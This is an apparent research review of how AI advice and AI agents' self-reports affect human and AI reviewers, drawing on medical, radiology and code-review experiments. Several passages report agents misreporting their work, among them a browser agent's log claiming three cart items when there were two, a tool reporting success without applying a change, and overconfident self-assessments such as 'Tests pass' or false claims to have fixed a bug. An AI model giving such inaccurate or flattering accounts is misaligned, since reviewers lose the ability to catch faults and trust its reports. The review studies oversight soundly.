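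In medicine, the broader evidence favours showing the advice immediately. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, which found that clinicians gained more from AI when they saw its output alongside the case than when they judged first. The meta-analysis's abstract, reproduced in HIFA's *Nature: Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, adds that junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. If most of the 52 studies used only one of the two designs, the difference may partly be due to the tasks and AI systems they used. Still, the result is what one would expect if people ignore good advice once they have committed to a judgment.

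*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of whether it matters if people see a language model's advice before or after forming a judgment. Seventy doctors diagnosed written cases based on real patients, with help from a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave theirs first. In both groups, the system could also compare the doctor's reasoning with its own.

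Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered on their own first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 8 points in favour of seeing the AI first, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of 10 points or more. But the AI-first group scored significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment.

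These doctors made more use of advice given after their first judgment than the veterinary radiologists had. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. One likely reason is that the trial required them to revise or keep their answers after reading a detailed analysis, whereas the radiologists saw only flags and confidence levels. The AI alone also averaged 87%, well above the unaided doctors, so changing an answer to match the AI's usually improved it.

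Doctors in the trial's AI-second group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI's output tended to repeat those answers despite instructions to disregard them. In a matched sample, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. Part of the AI-first advantage might therefore come from better advice rather than from the order in which doctors read it. Artifact-first review avoids this problem if the agent writes its report before it learns what the reviewer thinks.

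The trial is less informative about harm because Everett and colleagues do not separately report how the two groups performed when the AI was wrong, which is when delaying the advice should help most.

### How much harm wrong advice does

Wrong advice made radiologists' ratings much worse in an experiment on breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

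| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct. Experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of those mammograms right. This suggests that an organisation could easily overestimate its reviewers if it tested them only on sound work with accurate reports.

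Dratsch and colleagues did not vary when the radiologists saw the suggestion, so the experiment cannot show whether showing it later would have helped. These figures also compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions, but don't include readings made without one. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read.

A later eye-tracking study suggests that wrong advice causes some misses by reassuring reviewers, who then search less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, reports that radiologists' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark a cancer. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment with financial briefs also seems to have searched less when reassured.

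Neither mammography experiment means that radiologists should work without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes MASAI, a randomised Swedish screening trial with more than 105,000 women. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women in both groups. Sánchez considers the evidence that AI causes harm weaker, because it comes from single or poorly controlled studies. But a team can benefit from AI overall and still do badly on the cases where the AI is wrong.

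Rosbach and colleagues estimated a smaller harm in a more recent study. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did the same two weeks later with an AI's estimates on screen. They had only ten seconds per image for half the images in each round. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Participants gave the AI's estimate an average weight of 0.51. The average was 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it, so people followed the AI more when they were rushed. More experienced participants gave the advice less weight. The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

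The results look worse when judged by a clinical cutoff. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and participants switched to the AI's side of that cutoff in 67 of 560 estimates. In 29 of those cases they corrected a wrong answer, and in 38 they abandoned a right one. Advice can bring estimates closer to the truth on average while making the decisions that depend on them slightly worse. Participants did not abandon right answers more often under time pressure, but when they did abandon one, their estimates were further off than without it.

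The weight of 0.51 probably overstates the AI's influence. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the measure that ranges from 0 to 1, so even a move away from the advice counts as positive. In the example above, going from 20% to 15% would score about 0.17 instead of −0.25. People also give somewhat different answers when they repeat a task after two weeks, and no comparison group repeated it without AI. In a statistical model that took direction into account, the weight on the AI was 0.44, which is still substantial, but this estimate also doesn't separate the AI's influence from ordinary changes between rounds. Everyone saw the advice in the second round, so the study did not test the effect of order either.

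*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows why such a comparison group matters. Thirteen family doctors carried out 260 simulated consultations, some with a language model suggesting diagnoses throughout. When the model's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' first diagnoses matched it. But 38.8% also matched when the doctors could not see the suggestion, because people and models often make the same mistake. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Delaying the advice can only prevent errors that the advice causes, not those the person would have made anyway.

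People can also trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team. The AI outperformed most of the radiologists, but its help did not improve their average accuracy. The team concluded that the radiologists had given its output too little weight. Withholding AI advice until such people have formed their own judgment might make them discount it even more.

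### When delay improves decisions

Whether delay helps depends on how often it stops people from following bad advice and how often it stops them from following good advice. Consider a question with two possible answers, such as the one in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where people judged whether a used car was reasonably priced or overpriced with advice from GPT-5.1. Let h be the person's accuracy without advice and a the AI's accuracy. When the AI is right and the person would have been wrong, the person follows it with probability g. When the AI is wrong and the person would have been right, the person follows it with probability b. If the two make mistakes independently,

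final accuracy = h + a(1 − h)g − (1 − a)hb

The second term is the gain from good advice and the third is the loss from bad advice. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time. Seeing the advice with the case, they follow it in 70% of the cases where it would correct them and 50% of those where it would mislead them. If they answer first, these rates drop to 40% and 20%. (All these numbers are invented.)

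| AI's accuracy | Advice with the case | Advice after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68.6% | 71.6% |
| 75% | 77.0% | 75.5% |
| 90% | 85.4% | 79.4% |

Delay here reduces both rates by the same 30 points, so it helps exactly when the AI is less accurate than the person. The AI was more accurate than the people it advised in both the veterinary experiment and the trial with doctors, so it is unsurprising that delay did not improve their overall results.

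Delaying AI advice is more useful if it makes people selective about which advice they follow. If answering first reduced how often people followed good advice only to 60%, but still cut how often they followed bad advice to 20%, their accuracy with the 75%-accurate AI would be 80.0% instead of 77.0%. The veterinary radiologists mostly kept their first answers whatever the AI's output was, so they did not become selective in this way.

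Showing people an AI's evidence without its verdict may work better than changing when they see its advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people checked facts with help from an AI. When they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on items where the verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm. More persuasive forms of help were the most useful when the AI was right and the most harmful when it was wrong, and did not raise overall accuracy. These results cover only items on which the AI was fairly unsure.

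*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern when people saw an AI's two most likely answers. Their accuracy was 17.4 percentage points above the human baseline where the AI was right, and not significantly different from it where the AI was wrong. For an agent's work, the closest equivalent to giving evidence without a verdict would be showing a reviewer the test output without the sentence "all tests pass".

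### Why a self-report is different from advice

AI advice is a second opinion on the question a person is trying to answer. For example, an AI might flag a finding on a scan while a radiologist is deciding whether one is present. An agent's report differs because it describes the work under review and is written by the agent whose work is being judged.

Errors in an agent's report on its own work are more dangerous than a radiology AI's errors, because they are most likely where the work is faulty and the reviewer most needs help. A radiology AI did not create the X-ray, so its mistakes need not coincide with the animal's illness. But if an agent misreads its task, that one mistake can cause both the fault and the false statement about it. In the login example, an agent that treats a per-session limit as sufficient will write the wrong code and then describe it as finished.

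An agent's report is usually favourable too, while a diagnostic AI can argue for either answer. Imagine 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, all with reports that amount to "this works". As advice, these reports are right 80% of the time, yet they can never alert the reviewer to a fault. If the reviewer's unaided judgment is right on 70% of both sound and faulty changes, and they follow the reports at the rates used above, the results are:

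| | Faults found (of 20) | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 14 | 24 | 70% |
| Report with the work | 7 | 7 | 80% |
| Report after a first judgment | 11 | 14 | 77% |

When the report is delayed, the reviewer finds about four more faults but raises about seven more false alarms, and overall accuracy falls by 3 percentage points. The reviewer's d′ is roughly 1 in all three rows, so the reports mainly make the reviewer less willing to object. If a missed fault wastes ten hours and a false alarm wastes one, delay is clearly worthwhile in this example, even though it would count as a failure in an experiment that measured only accuracy.

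## Code review experiments with human and with AI reviewers

Code reviewers judge finished work, often after reading what someone else wrote about it, so their task is closer than a radiologist's to reviewing an AI agent's work alongside its report. Researchers have varied an earlier reviewer's comment, the order of the files, and labels saying who wrote the code. None of the experiments with human reviewers described here varied the author's own description of a change, so each shows only part of how a self-report might affect reviewers.

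### An earlier reviewer's comment

Most review tools immediately show reviewers their colleagues' comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether seeing such a comment narrows a reviewer's attention. Their 85 participants, most of them experienced developers, each reviewed one of two small Java changes. Each change contained three planted bugs, two of the same type and one of another. About half the participants, chosen at random, saw a comment that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers expected them to find the other matching bug more often and the unrelated bug less often.

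In one change, the comment concerned a crash that occurs when a method receives a missing value. Reviewers seldom look for this because they expect the calling code to prevent it. Of the 21 people who saw the comment, 13 found the second bug of this type, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not see it. In the same two groups, 14 of 21 and 14 of 17 found the unrelated bug, a difference that was not statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments act as reminders without distracting people from other bugs.

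The evidence that the comment works as a reminder is convincing, but the evidence that it doesn't distract reviewers from other bugs is weak. Reviewers who saw the comment were about 16 percentage points less likely to find the unrelated bug, and with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 43-point loss to an 11-point gain. The result for the other code change, which 47 people reviewed, is slightly more reassuring. Its comment pointed out a bug of a type that reviewers normally look for, and had no detectable effect on whether they found either type of bug. But the researchers measured only whether people found the planted bugs, so they would not have noticed an increase in false alarms.

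The comment also differed from a typical self-report because it was a correct warning. An agent that admits one weakness in its login code might similarly remind a reviewer to look for others like it, but a statement such as "Limit of five attempts added" contains no such reminder.

### The order of the files

Tools such as GitHub list the files in a change alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the number of changed lines and whether the file contained tests.

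The researchers then ran an experiment in which 106 developers reviewed five short files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and they swapped these two files for about half the participants.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule leaves out one membership level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" statement, so the wrong shipping cost applies | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

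Only the difference for the discount bug was statistically significant. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, which suggests they paid less attention as the review went on. Yet more than 70% denied that a bug's position had affected whether they found it. Reviewers who say they put little weight on an agent's description might also be wrong about what influences them.

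A pull request description can also affect where reviewers start reading. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that authors use it to direct reviewers to the difficult parts of a change. This helps when the author knows which parts are difficult, but an agent that has overlooked the session problem will direct reviewers elsewhere, and they may be tired by the time they reach the relevant file.

The discount bug also shows why reviewers need some text. The documentation above the function said that customers at levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, but the code left out level 2. Without the documentation, a reviewer could not have known this was wrong. Still, 22 of the 56 people who saw this file first missed the bug, so having the right text next to the code does not ensure that people compare the two.

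That text described what the code should do, whereas a self-report describes what the agent believes it did. If an agent misunderstands the task and writes documentation that matches its code, the reviewer won't see a conflict unless they check the original request.

Spadini and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments on review order. In one, Baum and colleagues found no substantial evidence that the order of a change's parts affects review performance. In the other, reviewers who read the test code before the main code found more defects in the tests and the same number in the main code, but fewer maintainability problems in the main code. Changing the order may therefore shift attention without increasing it overall. Reviewers who read the code before the agent's report might likewise find more faults in the code but then check the agent's claims less carefully.

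### Labels that identify the author

People who review an agent's pull request usually know that a machine wrote it. If knowing this makes them much more careful, a misleading report should do less harm.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used a camera to track the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code before AI coding tools became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

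Participants looked at code longer when it had the label. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage, but the label made little difference for very short passages. Their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length with or without the label, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, so people's accounts of their own reviewing were again not quite right.

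The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so it is unknown whether the extra seconds helped. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Seven read it as documentation, five treated it as a requirement to check the code against, and two did both. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from comparing the code with the prompt rather than from suspicion of AI. A prompt seems safer to read first than a self-report, because it describes what somebody wanted and doesn't include a claim that the agent achieved it.

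In the largest experiment on labels, described in Rahman and colleagues' review of earlier work, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject code revisions labeled either human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

This is hard to reconcile with the survey by Rahman and colleagues, in which most practitioners reported less initial trust in AI-written code. Perhaps their suspicion fades once they have code to judge, or matters more for a whole pull request than for a single revision. Whatever the explanation, the effect of complexity is worrying, because complex code also gives reviewers the most reason to rely on the author's account.

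Smaller experiments have had mixed results. Rahman and colleagues report that 37 students in a study by Huang and colleagues accepted slightly fewer pull requests when they were labelled as machine-written, though the label referred to an older type of repair tool. Tang and colleagues found that, among 28 students, those who knew a language model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and were better at repairing it. Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, gave 37 students patches supposedly written by either a senior developer on $100 an hour or a junior one on $40. Students distributed their attention differently depending on the supposed author, but their performance did not differ significantly. Labelling a patch as high priority changed how long they took and how highly they rated its quality, but not whether they accepted it.

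Labels thus seem to affect how people look at code more reliably than they affect what people decide about it. However, "an AI wrote this" is not a claim that the code works, so the weak effects of labels are not evidence that a claim like "all tests pass" is harmless.

### The author's own notes

A study at Cisco that ended in 2006 provides observational data on authors' notes. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes the study's 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had annotated the change for the reviewers before they started. Reviewers found far fewer defects in these reviews than in the others. Conley's blog post about the study quotes its finding that the most common number of defects in annotated reviews was zero.

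SmartBear, which ran the study and makes the review software Cisco used, considered two explanations. Authors may have noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes. Or the notes may have distracted reviewers into confirming that the code did what each note described without asking whether it should. AgileConnection calls this a "matching game".

The number of defects found does not show which of these explanations is right. Suppose a change starts with five faults. If the author fixes four while annotating it and the reviewer finds the fifth, the review records one defect and no faults remain. The review would also record one defect if the author fixed none and a distracted reviewer found only one, but four faults would remain.

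SmartBear therefore read a random sample of 300 annotated reviews and concluded that the code had been cleaner. Reviewers often argued with the notes, and many clearly thought about other parts of the code. This is decent evidence that the notes did not stop reviewers from thinking altogether. But it cannot rule out that the notes made them miss some defects, because nobody knows what the same reviewers would have found without the notes. Conley points out that the study does not report how often reviewers found defects in the lines that authors had annotated.

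A count of faults found after the review would be more informative, because it should be lower if annotated code was cleaner and higher if the reviewers were distracted. Authors also chose whether to annotate, so those who did may have been more careful programmers. Reviewers at Cisco found fewer defects per line in changes of more than 200 lines, so annotated changes would also look cleaner if authors mainly annotated large ones. Experimenters could avoid these problems by planting faults after the author has finished the notes, then showing the notes to randomly chosen reviewers.

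If SmartBear was right, the benefit at Cisco came from authors rechecking their work, so it is not a reason for reviewers to read an agent's report first. An organisation could require an agent to recheck its code and explain every change, then withhold the explanation from the reviewer.

*Towards debiasing code review support* (Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that amounts to report-first review. A guide led reviewers through the author's comments one at a time before they began their own review. Nobody skipped a change in the first test, but the researchers noted that the guide could bias what reviewers wrote. Participants in the second test complained that they could not comment while in the guide, a restriction the researchers kept because they wanted reviewers to understand the whole change first. The researchers tested the guide's usability with eight people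 in total and did not measure fault detection, so the study identifies a possible bias but does not estimate its size.

### AI reviewers and cues outside the code

Experiments with AI reviewers can easily change the text around a piece of code and keep everything else the same. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026), eight models judged 870 functions written in C or C++. Half contained a known security vulnerability, and the other half were the repaired versions. A sentence before the code described its author, the purpose of the review or the result of an earlier check. Each kind of sentence had a reassuring and an alarming version. For example, the models read that an automated analysis had marked the code either "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE".

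These sentences changed the verdicts of all eight models, but detections and false alarms rose and fell together. When the earlier verdict was "VULNERABLE" instead of "SAFE", Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged vulnerable functions 28 percentage points more often and repaired ones 32 points more often. Across all models and cues, a one-point change in the detection rate went with a 0.99-point change in the false alarm rate. Shahriar and colleagues compare the cues to a volume knob because they change how often a model flags code without making it better at telling good code from bad.

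There is a problem with applying this conclusion to competent reviewers. Where H is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate, the share of flagged functions that are really vulnerable in a half-and-half set is

precision = H / (H + F)

Precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55 in the experiment. At 0.5, H equals F, which means the reviewer is guessing. These models could barely distinguish the vulnerable functions from the repaired ones, so they had almost no sensitivity to lose. The experiment is good evidence that cues change how readily models flag code, but it cannot show that a good reviewer would stay as sensitive after reading a misleading report.

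Counting verdicts can also overstate how many faults reviewers find. GPT 5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions only when it read that a principal security engineer had written them. It correctly identified the vulnerability in two, partly identified it in two more, and gave a wrong reason for the other five. An experiment with people should therefore ask reviewers what the fault is as well as whether they would approve the change.

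For five of the models, an earlier verdict of "SAFE" lowered detection by an average of 11 points compared with a neutral prompt. Saying that the code had passed its pre-merge security checks, which is closer to "all tests pass", lowered it by only 4. But GPT 5.2 flagged less code after an explicit "VULNERABLE" verdict than after "SAFE", and Mistral Small 3 reacted in opposite directions to the explicit and softer wordings.

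The largest effects came from statements about why the review mattered. A sentence about the benefits of correctly recognising safe code reduced detection of the C and C++ vulnerabilities by 25 points on average. In another version, asking the models to find violations of coding guidelines raised detection by 16 points. For these models, how an organisation words the review instructions could matter more than whether it includes the agent's report.

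### False reassurance and false alarms

A reviewer can check many claims in a self-report against the code, whereas an author's job title has no direct bearing on whether a particular line is correct. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied such checkable claims by giving AI reviewers notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, and making some of the notes false. These were either false assurances, which reported that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms, which reported that an existing check was missing. One false assurance cited line 12 as a check that a number was not negative, when line 12 only ended the function. The reviewer could refute each false note by reading the code.

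False assurances did more harm than false alarms. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of 83 vulnerable functions when it had true notes about the relevant operations, but 64% when it had false assurances about them. False alarms helped it judge repaired functions. It correctly cleared 79% of them with false alarms and 67% with true notes. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, and false assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the study's 11 model configurations.

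One possible reason, judging by the models' answers, is that they investigated false alarms more often than false assurances. A model typically responded to a false alarm by going to the line, finding the check and rejecting the note, but it more often repeated a false assurance and moved on. By an automated count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate step to check every claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could recognise most of the false assurances but usually did not try to unless asked.

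Effort therefore seems to matter here too, as it did for the AI reviewer that checked Lijo's financial briefs. But effort may not be the whole explanation, because confirming that a check is absent is harder than finding one that exists. In the 57 pairs of functions with both kinds of note, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 of the 57 repaired functions, but every false assurance in only 36 of the 57 vulnerable ones.

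If the notes merely changed how willing models were to flag code, both kinds of false note should move verdicts by similar amounts. Liu and Gao tested this with

asymmetry = rise in "safe" verdicts from false assurances − rise in "vulnerable" verdicts from false alarms

Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances raised "safe" verdicts by an average of 11 points across the seven new models, while false alarms lowered "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. The two effects differed by 16 points (not 17, because of rounding), with a plausible range of 10 to 24. So when reviewers can check a claim, whether they do depends partly on whether it is reassuring or alarming. This goes beyond the volume knob that Shahriar and colleagues describe.

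But the 11-point drop for deepseek-chat probably overstates the harm of a false assurance compared with no note. The false assurances replaced correct warnings in the true notes on vulnerable functions. True notes had raised the model's detection by about 6 points compared with no notes, although this gain was not statistically significant. So perhaps half of the drop came from losing a useful warning, and hiding a false assurance would recover only the other half.

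Liu and Gao also tested a method very similar to artifact-first review, in which the model judged the code without notes, then received the notes and reconsidered. In a development test, this improved detection by only 5 points when the notes contained false assurances, but it made true notes more useful, raising overall accuracy by 5 points. A second method raised detection under false assurances from 59% to 72% in the same test. The model checked each claim in a separate step and was then shown which claims the code contradicted.

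The separate check also helped deepseek-chat on new code, raising detection from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Liu and Gao did not test delay on the new code, so the small benefit of delay is uncertain. Still, the comparison suggests that delay helps little if the reviewer eventually reads a false claim without checking it.

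Presenting the assurances as claims to verify at first raised fault detection from 64% to 82%. On a fresh set of functions, it raised detection only from 38% to 45%, and the difference was no longer significant. One encouraging result from a new prompt is therefore a poor basis for a review procedure.

### Removing the implementer's self-assessment

A small experiment on a personal project page comes closest to testing whether reviewers should see an agent's report, although all its reviewers were AI models. In *cross-agent-review*, the pseudonymous ribrewguy tested a tool that removes the implementer's self-assessment before another model reviews the code. The experiment used six code changes, five with a planted bug and one without. Each change came in four versions, one with no self-assessment and three with self-assessments that expressed mild, moderate or strong confidence in the work.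 The mild version included the statement "Tests pass."

Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, reviewed each version twice, for 96 reviews in total. All columns of the table except the last give results for the ten reviews of faulty changes in each condition.

| Self-assessment | Bugs found by Claude | Rated critical by Claude | Bugs found by Codex | Average findings by Codex | Claude's average findings on the faultless change |
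|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 10 of 10 | 9 | 7 of 10 | 9.4 | 12.5 |
| Mild confidence | 10 of 10 | 6 | 8 of 10 | 2.6 | 11.5 |
| Moderate confidence | 10 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 10 | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| Strong confidence | 10 of 10 | 7 | 10 of 10 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Showing reviewers the self-assessment did not consistently make them find fewer bugs. Claude found every bug in every version, so these bugs were too easy for Claude to test whether the self-assessment made it miss any. Codex found at least as many bugs with a self-assessment as without one.

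Its perfect score with the strongly confident version is probably misleading, because some of those messages hinted at the bug. One contained the phrase "addressed the path traversal concern", when the bug was that users could still reach files outside the permitted folder. Such a hint would be unfair in a test of anchoring, but real agents also write sentences like this. A false claim to have fixed a named problem can help a reviewer who takes it as a suggestion of where to look.

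ribrewguy considers the lower severity ratings the clearest sign of harm. Without the self-assessment, Claude rated the bug critical in 9 of 10 reviews, compared with 20 of 30 when it saw one. A gap this large could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.23 in Fisher's exact test), and the reviews cover only five different bugs. It is not even clear that the lower ratings were worse. By ribrewguy's own standard, just one of the five bugs was critical, three were high severity and one was medium. The reviews with a self-assessment were therefore closer to the intended ratings, and Claude seems to have exaggerated the severity when it saw none.

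The drop in findings is also ambiguous. On the faultless change, Claude reported an average of 12.5 problems without the self-assessment and 6.0 with the strongly confident one. ribrewguy counts this as support for removing the self-assessment, but if most of the extra findings were false alarms, reporting fewer is an improvement. On the faulty changes, Codex reported about two to four times as many findings without the self-assessment. Some of these may have been real problems that nobody had planted. ribrewguy infers that most were real because Codex marked few of them as minor, but a reviewer can be wrong about a problem it considers serious.

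The experiment also changed two things at once, because the reviewer was told to be adversarial only in the version without a self-assessment. Instructions had large effects in the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, so the adversarial instruction might explain the extra findings here even if the self-assessment had no effect. A program graded the reviews by keyword, with an estimated accuracy of 90 to 95%. The tool being tested was ribrewguy's own.

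This is weak evidence on whether to hide an agent's report. It is no evidence on whether to delay one, because no reviewer saw the self-assessment late. A more useful experiment would give every reviewer the same instructions, use harder bugs, and include accurate self-assessments as well as overconfident ones. ribrewguy proposes adding accurate self-assessments, along with false ones that the code directly contradicts.

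### From AI reviewers to people

A person who has found the session problem in the login code cannot review that code afresh with a different message. Experiments with people therefore usually have to compare different reviewers, and Spadini and colleagues had only about 20 in each group. A model can review the same function under every condition with no record of its earlier answers. Liu and Gao collected 16,572 reviews this way. Researchers can use these inexpensive experiments to discard bad ideas and find promising ones before they recruit people.

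Reading order, however, does not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. A model normally receives the report and the code together as one text before it starts to answer, even if the report comes first. A person may read the report, form an impression, and open the code ten minutes later or not at all. Unlike a model, a person may also want to finish work for the day, and may be blamed for a fault that reaches customers. If such differences affect whether people miss faults, experiments with models may not reveal it.

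People and models may react differently to similar cues. Five open-weight models found an average of 18 percentage points fewer vulnerabilities when they were told that a principal security engineer, rather than a junior developer, had written the code. The students in the experiment by Yabesi and colleagues performed about equally well with senior and junior authors. With 37 students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and the tasks were different, but these results give little reason to think that people react as strongly as the models. Some effects also differ in direction from one model to another, so a researcher could predict opposite results for people depending on which model they chose.

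Experiments with models are more useful as a source of hypotheses. The most interesting hypothesis is that warnings prompt reviewers to look for faults, while assurances lead them to stop looking. The human evidence fits the claim about warnings, since developers who saw a comment about one unusual bug were much more likely to find another. None of these experiments tested the effect of assurances on people. A researcher could give developers the same faulty login code with one of two messages, either "the limit applies per account" or "I have not checked whether the limit survives a new session". If people behave like most of the models, those who read the assurance should miss the fault more often, even though both messages mention what they need to check.

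## Experiments with people checking an agent's finished work

In 2026, several research groups asked people to check work that an agent had already finished, which is close to a real handover. Participants missed many faults, often while feeling confident. The experiments varied how much of the agent's process people could see, and in what form. None varied the point at which people read the agent's own account, so the results can show which information helps reviewers but not whether reading order matters.

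### A false log entry about a pizza order

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies that used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent's screen shows a plan, a written description of each action and screenshots, and ends with a summary containing the final answer.

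In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, and a participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two.

Checking the work before reading the agent's report should prevent this kind of mistake, because a reviewer who wants three items would notice that there are only two. But this is a single case, and the participant might not have looked in the cart even without the log.

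The trace in this case was also partly a self-report, because the agent wrote the log's descriptions of its actions. A reviewer who opens the log to check the closing message may therefore read the same false claim again. Even a tool's output can be wrong. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes a bug in a code-repair agent where a tool returned a success message without applying the change. In a very small test, three of five people using a debugger that displayed the actual code changes found the bug, compared with one person in the group without the debugger.

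Looking at the artifact first would not have helped in another Magentic-UI task. Participants asked how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a youth ticket price that it could not find. Three participants noticed this, but none of them worked out the correct answer. The artifact was a single number, so reviewers could not tell from it that part of the calculation was a guess. They would need the agent's account, the trace or the aquarium's price list.

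### Summaries that made wrong answers look reasonable

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary gave a short justification of the answer, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants saw a question, the agent's answer and one of the summaries, and decided whether the answer was correct.

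| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. This may be why the flowchart, which emphasised the process, did worst. An agent's closing message could reassure reviewers in the same way by describing sensible steps, even if it contains no false claim about the result.

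However, each summary came with different questions, so the flowchart's questions may have been harder. The percentages for wrong answers are also based on only 23 judgments per summary. People spent longer with the specification and consulted the full trace more often, so some of its advantage may come from extra effort.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification, linking each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which is roughly

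g = (average with the new interface − average with the ordinary one) / standard deviation

with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

With the new interface, participants who recognised a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds to do so, instead of 271 (g = −0.65). Overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18). But participants who missed an error were more confident in their mistaken judgment with the new interface, averaging 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85).

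The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new interface did not improve detection in this sample. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from a drop in false alarms, from two to none. With only 12 participants, the other results are uncertain too. The plausible range for the effect on speed is −1.54 to 0.12, and for the effect on confidence it is 0.01 to 1.88. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two interfaces more similar.

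Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the extra confidence may have come from the green ticks beside completed requirements. They added the ticks by hand, following the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the trace wrongly described as met still got a tick. Participants then saw the false claim again in a form that looked like an independent check. A tidier report could do more harm than a plain one if nobody has checked its contents. But the agent's summary was available with both interfaces, so the study cannot show how people would have done without it, or if they had read it later.

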